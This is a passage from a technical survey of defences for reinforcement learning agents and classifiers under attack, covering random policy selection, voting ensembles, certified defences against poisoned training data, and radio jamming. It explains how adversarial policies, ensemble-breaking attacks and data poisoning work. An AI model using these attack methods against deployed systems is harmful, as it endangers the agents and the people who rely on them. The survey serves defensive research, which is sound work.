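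Panda and Guo also claim that the system is *antifragile*, meaning that it improves under attack. They prove a lower limit on the reward and argue that the reward must rise because the limit rises. That does not follow, since a reward well above a rising limit can still fall. Even if the selector improves as it learns, it can only get closer to the best policy already in the set.

Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023) give a sounder result in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. They analyse a version that uses normal instead of beta distributions, and note that the earlier version for successes and failures had no regret bound. They prove a bound for their version of order $\sqrt{TB}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $B$ is the number of stretches between changes. One of the constants exceeds $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, so the bound describes how regret grows in the long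 run but gives no useful figure for a real drone.

The bound also requires a particular discount,

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{B/T}$$

If Panda and Guo's selector trains for 800 steps at each of five attack strengths, $B$ is 5 and $T$ is 4,000, which gives a discount of about 0.965 and a memory of about 28 trials. Their value of 0.8 would suit an attack that changes every 25 steps. To choose the discount correctly, the defender has to know in advance how often the attack will change, which the attacker decides.

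## Choosing a policy at random

The selectors described so far learn from feedback, which may be slow, missing or influenced by the attacker. A defender can avoid relying on feedback by drawing a policy at random with fixed probabilities. An attacker who affects past returns can influence EXP3's draw but not this one. The protection comes entirely from the attacker having to commit to an attack without knowing which policy it will face.

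### A small game

Suppose a defender has two policies, A and B. Attack X makes A fail completely and leaves B unharmed, and attack Y does the reverse. Attack Z hurts both. The table gives the return in each case, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Attack X | Attack Y | Attack Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Policy B | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Even draw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If only X and Y exist, a defender who always uses A scores 0, because the attacker picks X. A defender who tosses a fair coin before each episode averages 0.5 whatever the attacker does. A biased coin does worse. If it picks A 70 per cent of the time, the attacker uses X and the average drops to 0.3. Game theorists call this kind of random choice a *mixed strategy*.

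If the attacker can use Z, no mixture of A and B can guarantee more than 0.1. A tester who looks for the worst attack on each policy separately will find X and Y but not Z.

Choosing a policy at random protects the agent only if the attacker can't find out which policy was chosen in time to exploit it, the policies have different weaknesses, and no single attack works on all of them. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises these concerns about an earlier scheme that picks one of three to six known image classifiers for each input. The scheme relies entirely on the attacker not knowing which classifier is in use, and one altered image might mislead all the classifiers.

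Even when the conditions hold, 0.5 is only an average. Against X, half the episodes still end in complete failure.

### How often to draw

A defender can draw a policy at random once per deployment, once per episode or at every step. The frequency affects what the attacker can learn and how much it benefits from that knowledge.

If the policy is drawn once per deployment, each robot keeps the policy it received. An attacker who has studied one robot may fail against the next. But an attacker who can return to the same robot will know after one failed attempt with X that Y will work.

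Drawing a new policy in each episode makes knowledge of the current one useless once the episode ends. The attacker may still recognise the policy from its first few actions. If it needs 20 steps of a 100-step episode to do so, it can use the right attack for the other 80. *Morphence-2.0* (2022), a defence for classifiers, warns that an attacker who guesses the number of models can work out which one is answering from the pattern of predictions. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who detects a random defence by sending the same probe several times, then discards probes with inconsistent answers. The attacker's rate of effective attacks rose by 16.7 per cent.

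Drawing a policy at every step leaves the attacker almost no time to exploit a policy it has recognised, but it can disrupt the agent's plan. If A steers left around an obstacle and B steers right, an agent that keeps switching between them may hit it. Frequent draws also give the agent more chances to pick the wrong policy. Suppose an episode has ten critical steps, and under attack X policy A makes a fatal mistake at any of them while B makes none. The agent survives half the time if it draws once per episode, but with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1 per cent, if it draws at every step. In a more forgiving task such as cart-pole, B's correct pushes might make up for A's wrong ones.

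*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about classifiers. If a random classifier labels an altered image correctly with probability $p$, it does so on all $N$ attempts with probability $p^N$. With $p=0.9$, an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. A classifier without randomness gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

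Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. As the number of attempts grew, it became less accurate than a version that used the same noise every time, even with 100 copies per vote. Frequent draws therefore suit tasks in which the attacker has to succeed often to do real harm, but are a poor choice when one success is enough.

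### Predators, prey and a known policy set

*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested a policy set against adversarial policies in two simulated chases. In Predator-prey, the defender's predators try to catch faster prey controlled by the attacker. World Communication adds food for the prey, a forest that hides any agent inside it, and a lead predator that sees everything and can direct the others.

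The attacker trains the prey by having them play against the predators. It has no access to the predators' networks and sees only part of the map. To handle this limited view, the attack method, SUB-PLAY, trains a separate policy for each number of predators a prey might see. With three predators there are four policies, for seeing none, one, two or three. Some of these situations are rare, so the method also shares experience between similar ones.

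The attack worked against a single fixed team. In one setting with two prey and three predators, the predators caught prey in 90 per cent of episodes when the prey followed a simple script, and in 58 per cent when SUB-PLAY controlled the prey.

Ma and colleagues then let the predators choose from a policy set and measured how much this changed the attack's effect. The 30 settings they tested varied in the number of prey and how much the prey could see. A change of −100 per cent would mean that the attack no longer worked.

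| Attacker's access | Largest reduction in the attack's effect | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| All the policies | 0.29% | 0.14% |
| One third of the policies | 43.39% | 9.68% |

The set of policies gave no protection against an attacker with access to all of them. When the attacker had access to only a third, the attack became weaker in 26 of the 30 settings and stronger in the other four. The average reduction was about 13 per cent, so the attack usually remained mostly effective even against policies it had not trained on.

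Ma and colleagues don't state how many policies the set contained or how often the predators changed policy, so the experiment can't show which timing is best. They trained three teams of predators for each scenario, differing only in random seed, and access to a third of the policies would be consistent with a set made up of these three teams. Teams trained in the same way probably share many weaknesses, which would give the attacker something like attack Z. The prey's tactics fit this explanation, because they raced to the edge of the map at full speed in different directions and dodged the predators there, which is likely to work against any slower team with similar training.

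Predators that followed a simple script did not share this weakness. They caught the SUB-PLAY prey in 31 per cent of episodes, compared with 26 per cent for scripted prey. But an auxiliary policy has to be good at the task as well as different. Adding the scripted predators to the set would not have helped, because the trained predators caught more prey even under attack than the scripted ones ever did.

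### Randomly deployed image classifiers

Researchers have studied random draws in more detail for image classifiers. In *What's in the box?!*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) propose giving each customer one model, drawn at random from a set with deliberately different weaknesses. They train all the models together and add a penalty whenever a change designed to fool one model also increases another's error.

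They tested four models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An attack built on one model cut that model's accuracy to zero, while the others stayed between 89 and 96 per cent. Attacks built on three of the models left the fourth at 97 per cent or more. But an attacker with all four could alter images so that no model scored above 0.1 per cent.

The models clearly had different weaknesses, yet a single small change to an image could exploit them all, so different weaknesses do not rule out an attack like Z. A larger set makes it harder to collect every model, though perhaps not hard enough. If customers receive each model equally often, an attacker has to buy about eight copies on average to collect a set of four models, and about 22 to collect a set of eight.

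Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested models given ordinary adversarial training from different random seeds. The most transferable attack in their tests, built on one of these models, reduced the others' average accuracy to 8 per cent. In a set of three models trained to have different weaknesses, the corresponding accuracy was about 90 per cent. This supports the suspicion that different seeds alone gave Ma and colleagues' predators little variety.

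### When the test attacks the wrong target

A random defence can also appear stronger than it is. Attacks on a randomly chosen classifier usually follow the gradient of the average loss over all the models. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this can amount to attacking an averaged model that isn't in the set. If one model is weak against a change to the left and another against a change to the right, the average direction may fool neither, even though an attacker who chose one side would succeed half the time.

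The ARC attack goes through the models one at a time. It finds a change that would fool the current model, combines it with the changes so far, and keeps the result only if this does not raise the expected accuracy of the randomly chosen model. On CIFAR-10, a published two-model defence scored 61.1 per cent under the usual attack but 40.7 per cent under ARC, which is lower than the 45.7 per cent scored by a single model with adversarial training.

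They also tested choosing with equal probability among three models trained to have different weaknesses. Each model was still about 87 per cent accurate under attacks built on another. Choosing at random gave an accuracy of 43.4 per cent under the usual attack but only 14.9 per cent under ARC, so ARC's altered images each fooled more than two of the three models on average.

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a draw between two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each model. Let $P$ be the share on which it can fool either model, but not both with the same change. An even draw then has the error rate

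$$\eta_{\text{draw}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$$

This is lower than the better model's error rate only if $P>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5 and $P=0.3$, the draw's error rate is 0.3. If the weaknesses overlap more and $P$ is only 0.05, the error rate is 0.425, and the defender should use the better model alone.

Dbouk and Shanbhag then used this theory to train better sets. They trained each new model on attacks against the whole random draw, including the new model itself. With a small network on CIFAR-10, five such models raised accuracy under ARC from 42.0 to 47.4 per cent, while five models that differed only in their random seeds reached 45.8 per cent. Random choice therefore gave a modest gain here. In theory, a draw from five equally robust models could cut the error rate to a fifth of a single model's, from 58 per cent to about 12, but the best set only reduced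 it to 53 per cent.

### From single images to whole episodes

As with classifiers, choosing a policy at random helps only if the attacker cannot tell which one was drawn and the policies have different weaknesses. Both SUB-PLAY and the classifier experiments showed little or no protection once the attacker could use the whole set of policies or classifiers.

The testing problem only partly applies here. The same averaging mistake can affect a gradient attack on the observations of several policies. It is less likely to affect an opponent trained by reinforcement learning, whose reward depends on the harm it actually does to whichever policy is chosen. If the probabilities stay fixed, the attacker can treat the random defence as part of its environment and train as usual. Training may still miss the best attack, so a weak result for the attacker doesn't prove that the defence is strong.

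An attack on an agent also lasts many steps, which gives the attacker time to identify the policy and respond. But an attacker with a small budget may have less room to combine several attacks in a false cart-pole observation, which contains four numbers, than in a CIFAR-10 image, which contains 3,072. This advantage is speculative, and it would not help agents that learn from images.

Training the policies with different algorithms may not give them different weaknesses either. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack on agents playing the Atari games Pong and Qbert. When the attacker has no access to the target's network, the attack is trained on substitute policies instead. It worked about equally well whether the substitutes came from one algorithm or from two or three. If the policies had very different weaknesses, the choice of substitutes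 should have mattered more.

### More diverse policy sets

Ma and colleagues suggest making the policies more diverse, replacing them regularly and varying the time of each switch. They did not test these remedies, but later work shows how a defender might diversify the policies.

Like PROTECTED, some methods add policies to cover gaps in the current set. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) does this for simulated computer networks with a method called *double oracle*.

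1. Find the best mixture of policies for the defender and the best mixture of attacks for the attacker, using only those found so far.
2. Train a new policy against the attacker's mixture and a new attack against the defender's mixture.
3. Add both to their sets and repeat.

In the small game, this procedure would find Z as soon as the defender began choosing between A and B with equal probability. The defender would then train a policy C to withstand Z. Suppose C scores 0.9 against Z but only 0.3 against X and Y. If the defender uses C 40 per cent of the time and A and B 30 per cent each, the average return is 0.42 against each of the three attacks. Using C alone guarantees only 0.3, and an even draw between A and B guarantees only 0.1.

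With exact best responses, double oracle reaches an equilibrium of the full game, where neither side can gain by changing its mixture. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate responses, so this guarantee no longer holds. *DiffFP* (2025) lists other drawbacks of such methods, including heavy computation, smaller gains as the set of policies grows, and poorly trained policies when each has a limited training budget. The method is also attack-aware.

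Other researchers directly reward policies for differing from one another. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) rewards each policy for working well with copies of itself and penalizes it for working well with the others, but applies this objective only to cooperative tasks. Panda and Guo use the entropy of the rewards, a measure of their unpredictability, to decide when to stop adding drone policies. Neither criterion directly measures whether one attack defeats every policy in the set.

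Defending by random choice requires keeping a diverse set of policies in use after training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a policy trained in a league, where agents learn by playing many different opponents. When the researchers deployed this policy alone and kept it fixed, a newly trained opponent succeeded against it about 94 per cent of the time.

### Replacing the policies

Regular replacement is meant to keep the attacker from ever having access to the whole current set. *Morphence-2.0* replaces its classifiers after a fixed number of queries and keeps spare sets ready. The spares must last longer than it takes to produce a new set. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) applies a related idea to power grids. The method generates five possible changes to the grid's defences, then either picks at random among the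 feasible ones or takes the one with the highest estimated value. The random choice is meant to stop attackers from reusing what they learned from earlier measurements.

For reinforcement learning agents, training time currently favours the attacker. With the stronger of Ma and colleagues' two training algorithms, the defending team of predators took about 32 hours to train on average, while SUB-PLAY trained the attacking prey in about 46 minutes. To produce new teams as often as the attacker could produce new attacks, the defender would need about 41 training runs in parallel.

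Replacement policies that take less computation to produce may be too similar to the originals. Ma and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the predators continually during deployment, but this gave only limited protection, probably because the policies changed too little. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (2021) tests periodically reloading saved policies in radio, which also takes little computation. But an attacker who remembers the old policies could prepare for their return.

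## Combining policies by vote

A random draw puts one policy in charge at a time. A vote asks every policy for an action at each step and carries out the most popular one. If $n_a(s)$ is the number of policies that choose action $a$ in state $s$, the system's action is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\,n_a(s_t)$$

When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the system can take their mean or median instead. The median is safer because a single corrupted policy can move the mean any distance but barely affects the median. If five policies propose 1, 2, 2, 3 and 90 degrees, the mean is 19.6 and the median is 2.

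Voting works best when the policies fail at different times. Suppose there are two possible actions, and each of five policies picks the wrong one 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only 5.8 per cent of the time. If they always err together, the vote is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the extra policies don't help. Voting can even increase the error rate. If an attack raises each policy's error rate to 60 per cent and the errors stay independent, the vote is wrong 68 per cent of the time.

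The policies' errors may not be independent, because an attacker can search for one false observation that misleads three of the five. If the search succeeds, the vote fails every time, whereas choosing a policy at random would still pick one that was not misled 40 per cent of the time. If the attacker can mislead only two policies, the vote is unaffected.

### One change that moves most of the votes

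Early evidence on combining defences came from image classifiers. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. One defence combined 21 classifiers for handwritten digits, with a generalist that knew all ten digits and 20 specialists that each knew only some. Its designers expected that an altered image could not fool all of them at once, so disagreement would reveal the attack. He, Wei and colleagues altered every test image so that the generalist and all the relevant specialists agreed on the same wrong digit. The changes had to be 81 per cent larger than those needed to fool a single classifier, but they were still small.

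They also combined three attack detectors that different teams had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The change an attacker had to make to an image rose only from 0.11 to 0.18 on their scale, which was still imperceptible. Images they built to evade just one detector also evaded each of the others between 18 and 96 per cent of the time.

Later researchers tried larger and more varied combinations. *ATHENA* (2020) trains many classifiers, each on a different transformation of the images, and combines them by majority vote or a similar rule. The reasoning is that many different transformations can together cover attacks that two or three would miss. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives reason for caution. It tests another combined defence on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. A standard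 set of attacks succeeded on at most 52 per cent of the images, while an attack designed for this defence succeeded on more than 85 per cent.

### Averaging filters in front of one policy

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) also combines several defences, but it uses only one driving policy. Three filters process each observation separately. One adds a little random noise, another is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct normal observations, and the third uses principal component analysis to keep only the main patterns of variation in the data. The system averages the three filtered observations and gives the result to the fixed policy, so there are no auxiliary policies that could outvote a bad decision.

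They tested the filters in simulated highway driving and in a simpler task where traffic merges, with 100 episodes for each condition.

| Condition | Highway: reward | Highway: collision rate | Merging: reward | Merging: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filters | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no filters | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Attack, one filter | 6.57 to 7.15 | 0.24 to 0.26 | 7.83 to 8.07 | 0.39 |
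| Attack, all three averaged | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The average did far better than any single filter. Mohan and colleagues suggest that when one filter fails on an observation, the others compensate. Averaging may also cancel some of the errors that the filters introduce. They give no results for the filters without an attack, so it is unknown how much the filters worsen normal driving.

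Mohan and colleagues tested only the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and they calculated its single step from the driving policy alone. An attacker who knew about the filters could include them in the calculation, since gradients can pass through all three. Earlier work by He and colleagues had warned that FGSM may fail where multi-step attacks succeed. They had also beaten a defence that compared a classifier's answers on an original image and two filtered versions. On small colour photographs, defeating that combination took less distortion than defeating one of its filters alone (0.60 compared with 0.95). Mohan and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work, so their results show protection against only one weak, static attacker.

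### Giving each poisoned trajectory one vote

A vote can come with a proof of robustness if something limits how many voters the attacker can reach. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) creates such a limit for poisoned training data. Its agents learn offline from a fixed collection of recorded episodes, called *trajectories*. The attacker may add, remove or rewrite some trajectories. COPA trains each policy on separate data, because one poisoned trajectory could corrupt every policy if they all trained on the whole collection.

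1. Assign each trajectory to one of $u$ parts, using a fixed formula that depends only on that trajectory. For Atari games, the formula adds up all the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by $u$.
2. Train one *sub-policy* on each part.
3. In use, let the sub-policies vote at every step, and break ties by a fixed order of the actions.

The formula in the first step ensures that changing one trajectory never moves another to a different part. Adding or removing a trajectory therefore affects only one sub-policy. COPA counts rewriting a trajectory as two changes, because it can move the trajectory to a different part and so affect two sub-policies.

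Suppose action $a$ has the most votes and $b$ comes second. In the worst case, each corrupted sub-policy switches its vote from $a$ to $b$, which reduces the lead by two. After $c$ such switches, $a$ has $n_a-c$ votes and $b$ has $n_b+c$. Action $a$ still wins as long as its total is higher, or equal if the tie-break favours it. The largest number of changes it can survive is therefore

$$c_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-n_b-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

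where $t$ is 1 if $b$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 51 sub-policies split 35 to 16, the lead is 19 and $c_{\max}$ is 9. After nine switches the vote is 26 to 25, and a tenth would reverse it. The action is thus safe against nine added trajectories, or against four rewritten ones and one added.

The argument also applies when the defender has only the suspect data. If the vote is 35 to 16 and the suspect data differs from the clean data by at most nine changes, training on the clean data would have led to the same action. The proof shows only that the poison didn't change the action, which could still be a bad one.

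### From single actions to the whole return

An attacker who changes one action may send the agent into states it would not otherwise have reached, so guarantees for individual actions don't guarantee a minimum return. To find one, Wu and colleagues search through the possible episodes. For a given number of changes, they find which actions could win the vote in the current state. In the 35 to 16 example, only one action can win with up to nine changes, but both can with ten. The search follows every action that could win and repeats the process in each resulting state until the episode ends. The lowest return on any of these paths is a guaranteed minimum.

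This works only if the environment has no randomness and every episode starts in the same state. The number of paths can also grow very quickly. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million paths. Wu and colleagues therefore limited the search to 400 steps in the Atari game Freeway and 75 in Breakout. In their driving task, a full episode lasts only 30 steps.

The table gives their results with 50 sub-policies trained by deep Q-learning. The tolerance is $c_{\max}$ averaged over the steps of an episode and can be at most 25.

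| Task | Average tolerance | Reward, one policy trained on all the data | Reward, vote of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway driving | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

Freeway is easy to protect because the agent is crossing a road and should nearly always move forward, so most sub-policies agree. In Breakout, the paddle has to change direction often, and the average tolerance of about two allows only one rewritten trajectory. Tolerance drops below this average in the weakest states, which Wu and colleagues call *bottleneck states*. For example, when the ball is close to the paddle, the vote is nearly even and a mistake has serious consequences.

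Counting votes from several recent steps together is meant to strengthen bottleneck states. In one example, six sub-policies split 3 to 3 on the current step, so a single changed vote could change the result. Over the last seven steps, the count is 36 to 6. Each corrupted sub-policy can reduce that lead of 30 by at most 14, so two of them can't change the chosen action. This method helped slightly in Freeway. In the other tasks, the right action for an earlier step is often wrong for the current one, and counting four steps together cut the reward from 60 to 15 in Breakout and from 29 to 13 in driving. Voting also takes more computation. With 50 sub-policies and a variable number of recent steps, an episode took about 31 times as long to run in Freeway and 54 times as long in Breakout.

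### Adding noise instead of dividing the data

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for a search. They also train 50 policies and let them vote, but they limit each trajectory's influence by adding random noise during training. Researchers first developed the technique, called differential privacy, to protect personal data when publishing statistics from sensitive databases. It guarantees that changing a few trajectories can alter the probability of any training result only by a limited factor. Leaving out a small correction, the expected return after poisoning is at least

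$$J_{\text{poisoned}}\ge e^{-\lambda}J_{\text{clean}}$$

where $\lambda$ grows with the number of changed trajectories and shrinks as the noise increases. If the clean return is 20 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is 12.1. The bound also holds in random environments and for continuous actions. However, it applies to the average over all the policies that the noisy training could produce, so one unlucky set of policies could do worse.

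Liu and colleagues report that their method keeps at least half the return in Freeway with 7.17 per cent of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. In Breakout the figures are 2.05 and 0.0075 per cent. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the datasets differ greatly in size. Liu and colleagues used 976 trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout, while Wu and colleagues used 121,892 and 209,049 for COPA. The percentages correspond to about 70 poisoned trajectories compared with 10 for COPA in Freeway, and 75 compared with 16 in Breakout.

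They also compared the tolerance of single actions, using noise levels at which both methods earned similar rewards without poisoning. With deep Q-learning, their method tolerated an average of 58.7 trajectories in Freeway, compared with 10.1 for COPA. In Breakout, the averages were 7.6 and 6.6. The noise reduced the reward without poisoning from 20.1 to 16.6 in Freeway and from 385 to 321 in Breakout.

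### Voting over messages from other agents

Voting can also protect an agent against false information during deployment, if the information comes from several sources. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) considers teams of agents that send each other messages, some of which an attacker can replace with anything. Its defence, the Ablated Message Ensemble, runs the same policy many times rather than using many different policies.

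1. Train the policy without attacks, giving it only $k$ randomly chosen messages at each step.
2. In use, run the policy on every possible group of $k$ messages.
3. Take the most common action, or the median if actions are numbers.

If an agent receives $M$ messages and $c$ of them are false, the groups without a false message are in the majority when

$$\binom{M-c}{k}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{M}{k}$$

In a team of nine, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are false, 15 pairs are clean, meaning they contain no false message. Because these are a majority, the median action must lie within the range of actions the policy chooses from clean pairs. With three false messages, only 10 pairs are clean, and this is no longer guaranteed. Using one message at a time would restore the guarantee, since five of the eight are true, but the policy would have less information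 for each decision.

When actions are discrete, the winning action needs more votes than there are groups containing a false message. In the example with two false messages, 13 of the 28 pairs contain one, so the winner needs at least 14 votes, at least one of which must come from a pair with no false message. If this condition holds at every step, the return is no lower than the worst the policy could get from random groups of true messages. That worst return can still be low if some groups leave out important information.

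Taking the median also assumes that actions between two good ones are good. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving at 45 miles per hour when the clean groups suggest 40 and 50. But if some groups suggest passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median action could be to drive straight at it. Their bound on the return allows for this by including how much rewards and later states can differ within the range. It divides the result by $1-\gamma$, so a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies small differences at each step by 100.

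Sun and colleagues tested the defence on nine agents searching for food and ten distributors managing stock. Some attackers followed fixed rules, while others learned by reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's reward. With one or two false messages, the defended agents earned about as much reward as they did without an attack. With three, they still did better than undefended and adversarially trained agents, although the guarantee no longer applied. Under the learned attacks, the undefended and adversarially trained agents sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

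The defence relies on true messages overlapping. Each message appears in only seven of the 28 pairs, so a single lying agent has little influence, but so does a single agent that has noticed a real danger.

### Any attacker, but a limited number of corruptions

COPA and the message ensemble are attack-agnostic, so the defender needn't know how the attacker chooses its changes, how large they are or what it is trying to achieve. The proofs hold even if the attacker knows the whole defence, including COPA's formula for dividing the data. They are a much stronger basis for trust than a test against a few attacks.

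In return, the defender has to assume which channel the attacker will use and a maximum number of corruptions. Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on COPA if an attacker can change many trajectories or alter the training algorithm. In their Freeway data, someone who supplied 1 per cent of the trajectories would control about 1,200 of them, but COPA can tolerate at most 25 corrupted trajectories. COPA also assumes that the agent sees the true state once it is in use.

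Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the messages, because breaking into each channel takes effort. That is reasonable when the channels are separate, but if all the agents run the same software, one security flaw could let an attacker falsify every message at once. This kind of proof also doesn't work against the usual observation attacks, because they alter every reading at once.

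## How much knowledge of the attacker helps against radio jamming

A radio jammer can reach only a few channels at once, like the attackers that voting schemes can withstand, but it can pick new ones in every time slot. The defender has to use a channel that the jammer hasn't picked, so any clue about the jammer's next choice helps.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested three defences against the same learning jammer. Two assume nothing about how the jammer works. The third assumes the defender knows what type of learning algorithm the jammer uses. This is knowledge of how an attacker chooses its interference, one of the four kinds of knowledge distinguished at the start.

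### Sixteen channels and a learning jammer

The agent is a transmitter with 16 channels, two of which are good in any time slot. The good pair moves through the channels in a fixed order that the agent doesn't know. In each slot, the pair advances with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays where it is. The agent picks one channel per slot, receives a reward of 1 if the channel is good and −1 if it is bad, and learns nothing about the other 15. Its input is the record of its last 16 slots. It trains by *actor-critic* learning, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and a second (the critic) estimates how good the situation is.

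The agent's accuracy, meaning the share of slots in which it transmits successfully, was about 95 per cent after 500,000 slots of training. A version that tries a random channel in 10 per cent of slots, so that it can adapt to changes, scored above 85 per cent. Choosing a channel at random in every slot would give 12.5 per cent.

The jammer is also an actor-critic agent. It can block one channel per slot, and it chooses at the same time as the agent. The jammer starts without knowing the order of the channels or the agent's policy, but after each slot it finds out whether both sides chose the same channel and whether the transmission succeeded. Its reward is 1 for hitting the agent on a good channel, 0.5 for hitting it on a bad one, -0.5 for missing it on a bad one, and -1 for missing it on a good one.

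The agent also keeps learning, so a jammer that never paused would push it towards a new policy and then have to learn that policy. The jammer therefore alternates between two phases.

1. In the listening phase, it blocks nothing. It reloads its initial policy and retrains for 200 slots on what the agent does.
2. In the attacking phase, it blocks its chosen channel in every slot. It stops training once the agent's accuracy drops below 30 per cent, because an agent that is floundering has nothing useful to teach it.
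3. It returns to listening when the agent's accuracy climbs back above 30 per cent, or when the cycle has lasted 2,000 slots.

During the pause, the agent tends to return to its old policy, which the jammer has already learned to attack. Against the version of the agent that explores, this procedure cut average accuracy to 14 per cent, barely better than random choice. A jammer limited to attacking in 30 per cent of slots still cut accuracy to 34.6 per cent. The tests of the defences used the unrestricted jammer. It counts as an adaptive attacker because it keeps retraining against the defended agent, although its learning method and two phases were the same for every defence.

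### Spreading one policy's choices

The simplest of the three defences has no auxiliary policy. The trained network ranks the channels, and the agent draws from the ranking instead of always taking the top channel. As with a random choice among policies, the aim is to keep the jammer guessing. Fixed probabilities would take no account of how the agent is doing, so Wang and colleagues adjust them by *proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control*, a standard engineering method for keeping a measured quantity near a target. The probability of using the channel ranked $i$ is proportional to

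$$\max\big\{0,\;p_i+K^{P}_i A_{10}+K^{I}_i A_{200}+K^{D}_i\,(A_{200}-A'_{200})\big\}$$

where $p_i$ is its basic probability, $A_{10}$ and $A_{200}$ add up the accuracy over the last 10 and 200 slots, and $A'_{200}$ does the same for the 200 slots before those. The weights $K$ grow towards the bottom of the ranking. When accuracy is high, the agent therefore uses poorly ranked channels more often, and when accuracy is low it concentrates on the best ones. This looks backwards, but high accuracy often means that the jammer is listening, and that is the time to be hard to read.

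Accuracy rose from 14 to 39 per cent. The method requires no assumptions about how the jammer works, but it needs extra feedback. In this test, the agent could tell whether a channel had been good before the jammer blocked it, and if it had, the agent received a reward of 0.5 instead of −1. Without that information, accuracy was about 30 per cent.

### Two orthogonal policies

The second defence trains two auxiliary policies before any attack and makes them as different as possible in how they move between channels. Let $M_{\pi}[a,b]$ be the number of times policy $\pi$ transmits successfully on channel $a$ and then, a set number of slots later, on channel $b$. The correlation of two policies is

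$$R(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\frac{\sum_{a,b}M_{\pi_1}[a,b]\,M_{\pi_2}[a,b]}{\sum_{a,b}M_{\pi_1}[a,b]\;\sum_{a,b}M_{\pi_2}[a,b]}$$

Suppose two policies each make 100 successful moves, including ten from channel 3 to channel 4. That pair of channels adds $10\times 10/(100\times 100)=0.01$ to the correlation. If the second policy never makes that move, the pair adds nothing. Wang and colleagues call policies *orthogonal* when the correlation is negligible for every delay they consider.

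1. Make two copies of the trained agent.
2. Train the first copy with random exploration in 90 per cent of slots, favouring moves that the second copy rarely makes.
3. Switch exploration off for a short time and record the first copy's successful moves.
4. Exchange the roles of the two copies and repeat.

Two policies can have a low correlation and still be vulnerable to the same attack. If one used only channels 1 to 8 and the other only channels 9 to 16, their correlation would be zero, but a jammer could learn a single map of moves that worked against both, the equivalent of attack Z in the small game. Training therefore includes an extra term that pushes the two policies towards the same channels, so that they differ in the order they use them.

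One of the resulting policies usually moved to a neighbouring channel, while the other usually skipped the neighbours. They scored 80.5 and 71.5 per cent without an attack, so the primary policy remains the better choice in normal conditions. During an attack, the agent checks its accuracy every 2,000 slots and loads the other policy if accuracy is below a threshold such as 40 per cent, which forces the jammer to start learning again. Average accuracy was 50 to 52 per cent.

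### Imitating the jammer

The third defence adds a model of the attacker. The defender trains its own actor-critic jammer, the *imitation attacker*, to pick the channel the agent will use. The imitation attacker only predicts what the real jammer will do and never blocks anything itself. The reasoning is that two learners with the same aim and history should end up with similar policies.

If the jammer is predicted to choose some other channel, the agent uses its first choice. If the jammer is predicted to choose the agent's first choice, the agent draws a channel at random, with higher-ranked channels more likely, and more than half the time it gets a channel other than its first choice. The draw is random because the real jammer could also learn a simpler rule, such as always moving to the second-best channel.

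Accuracy rose gradually to about 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues started training the imitation attacker before the attack began, so the defence depends on preparation as well as on knowing the type of algorithm.

Changing the number of layers and nodes in the imitation attacker made no difference. Changing its rewards, including setting them to match the real jammer's, altered the final accuracy by less than 2 per cent. Across these settings, the imitation attacker chose the same channel as the real jammer 82 per cent of the time on average.

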